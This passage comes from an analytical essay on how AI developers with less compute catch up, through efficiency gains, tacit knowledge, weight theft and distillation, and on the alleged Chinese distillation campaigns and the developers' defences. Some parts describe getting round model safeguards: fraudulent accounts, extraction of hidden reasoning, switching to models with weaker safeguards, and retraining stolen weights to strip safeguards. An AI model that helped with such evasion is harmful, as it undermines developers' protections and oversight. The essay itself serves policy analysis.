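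At the frontier, these advantages were small compared with the growth in compute. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 per cent. The best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 per cent and had used about 5,000 times as much compute. Measured in log-odds, the score rose by 2.5. The extra compute alone would have raised it by 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which lowered it by 1.3.

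Below the frontier, by contrast, the major developers cut the compute needed to score 15 per cent by a factor of 50, and the factor was close to 8,000 when small developers were included. Shared progress and company technique contributed about equally to the major developers' reduction. Secret technique therefore seems most useful for reducing the compute that a given capability requires, and a follower without it may match an old score but need much more compute.

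I would not lean on the frontier result too heavily.

The compute figures for the large closed models are outsiders' estimates, and OpenAI's developer effect has a standard error almost as large as the effect itself. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added these models back, progress at the frontier depended less on scale. Their definition of company technique includes the use of teacher models, so some of the technique they credit to a company may come from its rivals.

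Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some models were probably specialised for particular tasks, but a company's methods evidently do not work equally well every time.

### Skills that people cannot write down

The main argument against easy copying is that breakthroughs depend on tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that bomb design relies on it so heavily that the world could partly lose the ability to design bombs. If designers retired without training successors, later designers would have to reinvent much of the work.

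The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb underestimated this practical side. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff was about 3,000. The basic physics was largely in place by 1943, and most of the extra work was engineering.

Written designs did not save later builders of the atomic bomb much time. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though several British scientists had worked on the American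 bomb.

Know-how often spread best through people who had already done the work. In the 1930s the physicist Ernest Lawrence and his group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. But Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that other laboratories often could not build one without hiring one of Lawrence's students. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but makes it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early.

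AI followers can also hire experienced people. Epoch AI cites people who moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI. But researchers also move to the leaders, who pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Followers may therefore lose as much know-how as they gain when researchers change employers.

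### What followers still spend on experiments

If know-how spread freely, followers could skip most experiments and put their compute into final training runs. Denain and Wu tested this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), using figures that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed before going public. Final runs took an estimated 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's R&D compute spending and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's. At OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion.

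MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers need less exploration, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Much of MiniMax's share also comes from its video models. Excluding those models' final runs lowers it to about 12 per cent, which is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research spending on those models from the total.

Three companies are too few to settle the question. The remaining money also pays for synthetic training data and unreleased models, and a follower might run experiments to invent something of its own. Still, MiniMax and Z.ai clearly could not just copy a leader's method and go straight to the final training run.

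### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The Soviet bomb is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it first appears, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war. No one can say how much of the four years went into that and how much into learning to design a bomb. The closest equivalent in AI to lacking a plutonium industry is a shortage of chips, which is a different obstacle from a shortage of skill.

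Dennis's other main example has a similar problem. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952 and gave its staff access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos. Livermore's first two tests failed, but they used new designs and materials, so the failures are weak evidence of how hard it would have been to copy an existing bomb.

AI followers have also been much faster. The Soviet and British copies of the bomb took longer than the original, while RoseTTAFold's academic team needed seven months and DeepSeek a little over four. This is probably partly because AI developers can test ideas cheaply on small models and see within hours or days whether they work. Bomb designers could run only a few full tests, and laws kept them from sharing what they learned.

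Tacit knowledge can also become explicit. Dennis describes how laboratories once relied on a single technician with "golden hands" to run the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. Now they buy a machine that does it. Open-source training software and DeepSeek's published recipe have done something similar for AI, and much faster. But this depends on developers continuing to publish, and in 2022 Cottier was 70 per cent confident that the three leading language-model developers would become more secretive.

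The comparison holds best for the newest methods, before anyone has built tools for them or written down what goes wrong. At that stage, a follower may know exactly what the leader achieved and still spend months finding out why its own version doesn't work.

### What a thief would get from stolen weights

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb. Someone who stole a model's weights would have something closer to the bomb itself, and could copy the weights as often as they liked. To use them, the thief would need suitable chips and engineers who know how to run large models, but not the leader's skill at training them.

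Stealing a model of GPT-3's size would have saved most of the cost. Cottier estimated that such a model could write 150 million words in a day for about $240 in compute. The largest deployment he thought viable would have cost about 20 per cent as much as developing the model (90 per cent interval 10 to 68). Today's leading models are larger and can use far more compute per answer, so a thief with few chips might be able to run one only slowly or for a few users.

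The thief could also train the stolen model further, including to weaken its safeguards. They could help train another model using the stolen model's complete reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, both of which a developer can hide from ordinary customers.

Stolen weights would reveal only part of how the developer made the model. They would not include the training data, the reinforcement learning environments or the record of failed experiments. A thief who could not build a successor would have a model that fell further behind with each new release.

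Stealing methods differs from stealing weights because a developer can apply a good method to every later model. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without it. The same essay suggests that spying will matter less in AI if progress comes mainly from scale. Findings by Mertens and colleagues suggest that it does at the frontier, at least for models without reasoning. A thief with few chips would probably gain more from the leading developer's weights, while one with chips to match that developer's might gain more from the methods.

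## How much can be copied by training on a rival's answers?

Any follower that can pay for a rival's answers can use distillation, and it works very well for narrow skills such as competition mathematics. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower approach a frontier model's performance across its full range of abilities with several times less compute. The published evidence suggests that Chinese companies use distillation heavily, but it does not show how much of their progress comes from it. American officials call it the core of how those companies develop AI.

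### From prompts to a trained student

The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student. For example, a developer that wants to improve its model's programming would go through four steps.

1. It chooses prompts that cover the skill, such as descriptions of faults in public software projects.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, often several for each prompt.
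3. It discards the bad answers, using automatic checks like those in reinforcement learning. Where no such check exists, another model can grade the answers.
4. It trains the student on the remaining answers, adjusting the weights so that the student becomes more likely to write the same text.

A small project needs few answers from a rival's model. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case comes from a Reuters review of Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is paying for an expensive query once and training on the answer repeatedly.

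### Matching probabilities and imitating text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them by minimising this loss:

loss = − Σₜ Σᵥ P_teacher(v) × ln P_student(v)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and the outer sum over every position t in the text. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position.

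A developer that has only the teacher's text minimises a simpler loss:

loss = − Σₜ ln P_student(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token that the teacher actually wrote at position t.

Suppose that in a proof the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "therefore" 0.3 and "but" 0.1, and then writes "so". With the first loss, the student learns from all three probabilities, while with the second it learns only that "so" was a good choice. Over many similar proofs, the teacher will write "therefore" about three times in ten, and the student will pick up the same proportions. Averaged over enough of the teacher's text, the two losses are equal, but the second is noisier, so the student needs more text to learn the same thing.

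Outsiders usually have only the text, because the developer of a closed model can hide its token probabilities. Even if outsiders could see the probabilities, they would not correspond to the student's if the teacher and student divide text into different tokens. With an open-weight teacher, anyone can compute the full probabilities. Epoch AI considers it inaccurate to call training on text alone "distillation", but most people now do.

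### Style in 2023, reasoning in 2025

Early attempts to imitate a leading model mostly copied its style. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks that the imitation data did not closely cover, the training closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT. The imitators had learned to write fluently and confidently like ChatGPT, and the raters often missed their factual errors.

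Gudibande and colleagues found that adding more imitation data helped little, but starting with a better model helped. Imitation could also work on a narrow task when they made training examples specifically for it.

Reasoning models gave followers something better to copy than answers alone, because they write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A student model that sees only the answer to a problem far beyond its ability learns little except that answer. A trace contains the intermediate steps, often including wrong turns and the checks that caught them. It is also much longer than the answer, and the student can learn from every token. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling these transcripts the most valuable kind of data for distillation.

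DeepSeek tested this openly by training several Qwen2.5 models on the output of its own R1, whose reasoning anyone can read. Epoch AI estimates that this required about 4 billion tokens of text and gives the results below. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

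| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active weights are the weights a model uses for any one token. R1 has 671 billion weights in total, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of its teacher's size.

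How much a smaller student loses depends heavily on the test. The 7-billion-weight student kept 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 per cent of its scores on AIME and GPQA. A developer could therefore make the copy look nearly perfect by publishing only the MATH results.

The Qwen models were already fairly good at mathematics before distillation, so the table does not show how much the students gained from their teacher. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek reports that the 32-billion-weight Qwen scored 47.0 per cent on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher, while the distilled version scored 72.6 per cent. For a model of that size, training on a strong reasoner's answers worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

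The improvement since 2023 may not be due to reasoning traces alone. The Qwen models were also much stronger to begin with than the ones Gudibande and colleagues used, and 4 billion tokens is about 27 times the size of their largest data set.

### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI estimated how much pre-training compute distillation saves by comparing the compute used for the distilled Qwen models with what ordinary models need to reach the same scores. The distilled models needed several times less on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. Such a large difference between two benchmarks is a reason not to trust either figure as a measure of general ability.

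There is less evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so distillation alone probably reduced the number of tokens needed by less than that. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from, yet in head-to-head votes people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual recall.

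One of these examples reduced the data needed and the other reduced the number of weights, and neither saving is easy to convert into compute. Epoch AI concludes only that the numbers "weakly suggest" a several-fold saving, probably less than the leaders' tenfold advantage in compute. It would also be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

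Training on a teacher model's answers saves a follower more money than it saves the teacher's owner. OpenAI had to pay to develop GPT-5 before it could make GPT-5-mini, but a follower can train on GPT-5's answers without paying that cost.

### Practice, and models that nobody can query

A student model trained only on its teacher's answers has not practised the task itself. This matters most in long jobs. If the student goes wrong on 1 per cent of steps, it will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. After a mistake, it may face a situation that never arose in the teacher's transcripts. Transcripts in which the teacher corrects itself help somewhat, but they don't cover the student's own mistakes.

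Reinforcement learning deals with this directly because the model learns from its own attempts. Epoch AI, following Lambert, thinks that reasoning well across many kinds of tasks typically takes a lot of reinforcement learning. A follower therefore still needs environments for it and the chips to run its model in them.

A rival's model can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by practising tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and such grades can serve as rewards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) used Claude to write tasks and tests. Both uses make practice cheaper to organise, but the student model still has to practise the tasks itself.

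A follower must be able to query a model to distil it. Once a model is public, distillation can start very quickly. Anthropic says that MiniMax, which was already distilling Claude, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. But if a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, distillation cannot shorten that delay.

### What the American companies say they found

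In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid training a competing model on Claude's answers without permission. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts on their models that month, according to Just Security.

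By September Anthropic had much larger numbers. The table sets its two disclosures side by side, and every count is a minimum.

| Company | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given | |
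| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but outsiders cannot inspect the account records. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American think tank SCSP, labels the figures in Anthropic's earlier disclosures as allegations that nobody has independently verified, even though SCSP wants Washington to act against the practice.

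The number of exchanges is also a rough measure of training data. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Z.ai used most of its 3 million exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have yielded 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 each, which is far more than the R1 distillation needed. At the same length, the 150,000 exchanges in the February count for DeepSeek would yield about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what that distillation needed. The February figures are therefore much stronger evidence against MiniMax than against DeepSeek.

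Anthropic alleged in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and used its responses as training data (The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot's customers in ten days. If Anthropic is right, some people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were getting Claude's answers, which matters for how people judge Chinese models.

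On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a smaller case. OpenAI had found operators extracting its models' hidden reasoning since early July, and it linked a core group of them to Moonshot. The campaign peaked at 16,000 requests over two days, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Alibaba's campaign against Claude peaked at nearly 3 million a day.

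OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most powerful model, in early September 2026. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* cited sources who said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used Astra's outputs extensively to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* names those models as DeepSeek's upgraded V4.1-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If The Information's report is accurate, Moonshot finished a model trained partly on Astra's answers within about two months of Astra's release. But the report rests largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm it.

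### The American government's case and the Chinese replies

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest official accusation in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

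Some details are hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out the month before Moonshot announced K3, so its answers could have contributed only to the last few weeks of training. Anthropic, which would have the records, says that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only Claude model it names in its account of Moonshot is Opus.

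Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and company and government documents. It found many cases of distillation done openly, and concluded that the practice had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating AI agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to put cheap AI into factories, but The Straits Times notes that they do not instruct anyone to distil American models.

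Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in Chengdu in July 2026. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation itself is not illegal, and American developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is mostly about breaking terms of service and using false accounts. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK.

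Another Chinese reply is that American companies distil Chinese models too. This would be easy, since many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and hard to detect, because someone who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no record with its developer.

### How much of the catching up does it explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

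The agencies' conclusion that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development does not follow from the evidence they cite, the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. A company might send 100 million requests because the answers are indispensable, or because they are a cheap way to get a small improvement.

The timing does not fit the official view very well either. SCSP's approximate reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index puts the American lead over China at about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the catching up came before the period they describe, and the gap widened during the first year of it. But Chinese developers may have been distilling earlier than anyone recorded, and the gap might have grown more in 2025 without distillation. SCSP also warns that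 benchmark scores cannot be used to tell gains from distillation apart from those due to Chinese engineering.

Better evidence would come from training the same student model with and without a rival's answers, as DeepSeek did with Qwen and R1. Anthropic says that distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. The campaigns were therefore probably useful, but we can't tell from this how capable the Chinese companies' models would be without them.

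### Do the developers' defences work?

Developers mainly try to protect reasoning traces because they are so valuable. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that sort requests, to spot extraction attempts. It requires some users to prove their identity, and it tries to trace suspicious accounts to a particular organisation so that it can ban them together. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers share intelligence with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If developers alter answers this way, an honest customer who looks suspicious would get worse ones without knowing it.

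Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that the amount of data harvested by distillers fell by around 90 to 99 per cent. The company's classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic has also given up significant revenue by turning distillers away.

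The fall in extraction is Anthropic's own measurement, and it covers only the extraction Anthropic detects. Even if the figure is right, the remaining extraction may be enough to train a rival model. Assuming 7,700 tokens per exchange, a campaign as large as Alibaba's at its peak, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day, would still collect 2.3 billion tokens a day after a 90 per cent cut. It would match the R1 distillation's 4 billion tokens in less than two days, or in about 17 days after a 99 per cent cut. A real campaign would probably do worse, because Anthropic often bans the accounts within two hours and not all of those tokens are reasoning. Still, distillation needs so little data that a defence has to stop nearly all extraction.

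Distillers blocked by one model can also switch to another. Z.ai wanted Fable's cyber skills for its GLM-5.3 model but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded its attempts, according to Anthropic. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models' safeguards were weaker. The Tribune reports that a US government testing centre later judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Fable's safeguards seem to have protected Fable without stopping Z.ai from getting a strong cyber model.

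Something similar may have happened in the autumn. Sources cited by IBTimes UK say that Anthropic's tighter defences pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag at its release in early November showed no slowdown, but it may be too early to see one because Moonshot could have collected much of its data before October.

A company can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct extraction.

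### Washington's threats

In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios complained that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He planned to share information about distillation campaigns with American developers and help them coordinate. ASIS International adds that the administration was exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable. On 23 July, the month of the Chengdu talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and export blacklisting would be "on the table" where distillation amounted to theft. By September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

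There is little sign so far that the warnings deterred anyone. Anthropic's largest counts are from May to July, after its first disclosure and the White House memo, although better detection may explain some of the increase. Uren (2026) was already pessimistic in early July in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

The threat of sanctions may be having more effect than the memo did. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked their industry regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers.

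## Can a developer with a tenth of the compute keep up?

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can probably stay within about a year of the leader, as long as its own compute grows at the same pace. Better methods and distillation shorten the lag, but a growing supply of chips seems to matter at least as much. American restrictions of November 2026 now threaten that supply for Chinese developers.

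### Where the compute goes

Developers use compute to run experiments, train final models and serve users. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. If MiniMax and Z.ai spent equal amounts, each had less than a twentieth of Anthropic's budget. The comparison leaves out Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a tenth is only a rough figure for a follower's compute.

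Serving users is probably the easiest use of compute to avoid. A developer that publishes its weights can leave much of the serving to hosting companies, which pay for their own chips, but it gives up revenue and records of how people use the model. It still needs chips to run the model during reinforcement learning.

A follower that knows what worked for the leader can skip some experiments, but MiniMax and Z.ai's spending suggests the saving is modest.

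The gap in spending on final training runs can be smaller than the gap in budgets, because a follower can put a larger share of its money into them. OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs in 2024, or 9.6 per cent of a research budget of roughly $5 billion. A follower with a tenth of that budget, $500 million, would spend $62 million on final runs if it matched Z.ai's share of 12.3 per cent, which would make the gap 7.8-fold. At MiniMax's share of 22.6 per cent, it would spend $113 million and the gap would shrink to 4.2-fold. MiniMax's share includes its video models, however, so the larger gap is the better guide for language models.

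### Better methods help the leader too

If a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10, only the leader can at first build a capability that needs 40. If better methods cut the requirement to 10 units, the follower can build it too. By then, the leader's 100 units do what 400 would have done before, so the leader can build something better.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater compute efficiency. More developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can get more out of the compute it already has (the performance effect). As a result, the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, and others reach it later.

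A shared improvement therefore leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. To gain on the leader, a follower needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader, such as distillation. Faster invention would also work, and scarcity arguably encourages it, because a small developer loses less on a failed training run and so can try riskier ideas.

Epoch AI thinks the leaders are more likely to invent faster. They have more compute for testing whether a method still works at large scale. Some inventions, including the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of compute, developed the transformer, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, and reasoning models.

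### How long a tenfold gap lasts

Suppose a follower can never afford more than a tenth of the compute that the leader used for a particular model. To match that model, it has to wait until methods are ten times as efficient. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, the wait is

years = ln 10 / ln g

If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs to a third, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold, and ln 3.3 replaces ln 10.

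| Yearly growth in efficiency | Wait without distillation | Wait if distillation saves a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 8 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 5 months |

The slowest rate has the best support. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate of 2.8-fold a year from earlier work by Ho and colleagues. The "Secret Sauce" paper estimates a 7.5-fold saving from shared progress since 2022–23, which is about 2.7-fold a year if it took two years. The 6-fold and 16-fold rates are included to show how much the result depends on the rate. The threefold saving from distillation is only one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold".

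Followers have trailed by about four to seven months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. These lags are shorter than the slowest rate of efficiency growth, threefold a year, would imply. At that rate, efficiency improves by a factor of only 1.7 in six months. Even with distillation, that makes up about half of a tenfold gap.

The calculation's main omission is that followers' compute also grows. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. If a follower's runs grow at the same rate, they stay at a tenth of the leader's compute, but each year's runs achieve 5 × 2.8 = 14 times as much as the previous year's. The follower then reaches the leader's current level after ln 10 / ln 14 years, or 10.5 months. Distillation shortens the lag to 5.5 months.

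These results are close to the observed lags, but that doesn't prove the explanation right. If the training gap were 4.2-fold instead of tenfold, the lag would be 6.5 months without any distillation. A follower that distils heavily could therefore look the same from outside as one that instead spends more of its budget on training.

The calculation also fails for DeepSeek's R1, which came out 130 days after o1-preview and used an estimated tenth of o1's compute. General efficiency gains over 130 days explain only a 1.4-fold reduction in compute. But the compute estimate for o1 is a guess, and both models owed much of their success to reasoning training, which Epoch AI says improves efficiency far more than most innovations.

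Epoch AI also thinks a roughly constant compute gap explains the roughly constant lag in capabilities, though with low confidence. It has little data on total compute budgets, and the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. The models with the most training compute are also not always the best. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, for example, were probably inefficient for their size.

### Could a fixed budget be enough?

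Gundlach and colleagues make a bolder claim: even a developer whose budget never grows will end up close to the leaders. Their argument rests on diminishing returns. They use this relationship between training compute C and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of the remaining loss above that floor.

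The comparison is between a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training and a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both, algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and chips 1.4-fold. The table shows the formula's results with these values.

| Years | Leader's budget | Meek developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
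| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, although the leader's spending advantage keeps growing. The leader could not sustain this spending growth for 20 years, because its final budget would about equal the world's annual economic output. If its spending levelled off sooner, the gap would close faster. The timing also depends on the scaling law. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years.

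The gap should narrow faster for people who only want to use a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume, from the slowest of several published estimates, that the size of model a fixed budget per token can run grows ninefold each year. A model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute to train, so as running costs fall, users can afford much better models.

Gundlach and colleagues' data support the claim about users better than the claim about developers. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best models. But when they grouped models by number of weights, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

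The argument also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, where there is less and less left to learn. Reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the leading developers' progress, can teach skills that the text does not contain. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model holds in that case.

### Accuracy can converge while task length diverges

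A 2026 sequel narrows the claim. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the answer depends on how people measure performance. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100 per cent on a benchmark, the leader and the follower approach the same ceiling and the gap between them eventually disappears. If it has no maximum, the gap generally disappears only when performance P grows extremely slowly with compute C:

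P(C) / log log C → 0 as C grows

Most measures without a maximum grow faster than that. One example is the length of task a model can complete. If a task has n independent steps and the model fails each one with a small probability ε, its chance of finishing the task is about e^(−εn). The longest task it can finish half the time therefore has about 0.69/ε steps, and halving the error rate doubles that length.

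In this idealised model, a developer needs about 90 times as much training compute to halve its error rate. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute makes about 43 per cent more errors. The table shows what happens when both developers cut their error rates tenfold.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step, early | 0.1% | 0.143% |
| Success on a 100-step task, early | 90.5% | 86.7% |
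| Task length at 50% success, early | 693 steps | 485 steps |
| Error rate per step, later | 0.01% | 0.0143% |
| Success on a 100-step task, later | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Task length at 50% success, later | 6,931 steps | 4,847 steps |

For the same two models, the difference in success rate on 100-step jobs falls from nearly 4 percentage points to less than half a point, while the difference in the longest job a user can hand over grows from about 200 steps to about 2,100.

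In chess, for example, an ordinary phone can now beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a supercomputer. But more compute can still help one chess program beat another.

Fogelson and colleagues also tried this with data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. They imagined a follower that matched the frontier at GPT-4 and then improved along the same trend, but more slowly. The gap in the length of tasks they could complete kept growing, while the gap in performance on tasks of a fixed length grew and then shrank. They call the results stylised estimates, not forecasts.

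The long run may also be too far away to matter to a buyer or a government. The theory predicts that a gap will close but not when, and gaps that eventually close widen first. Two of the theory's simplifications probably make convergence look quicker than it will be. It assumes that progress in algorithms is available to everyone, but leaders keep some methods secret. It also assumes that a better algorithm is equally useful at every scale, but separate work by Gundlach and others found that much algorithmic progress saves more compute in larger runs. Fogelson and colleagues reply that their long-run result holds as long as some shared progress continues.

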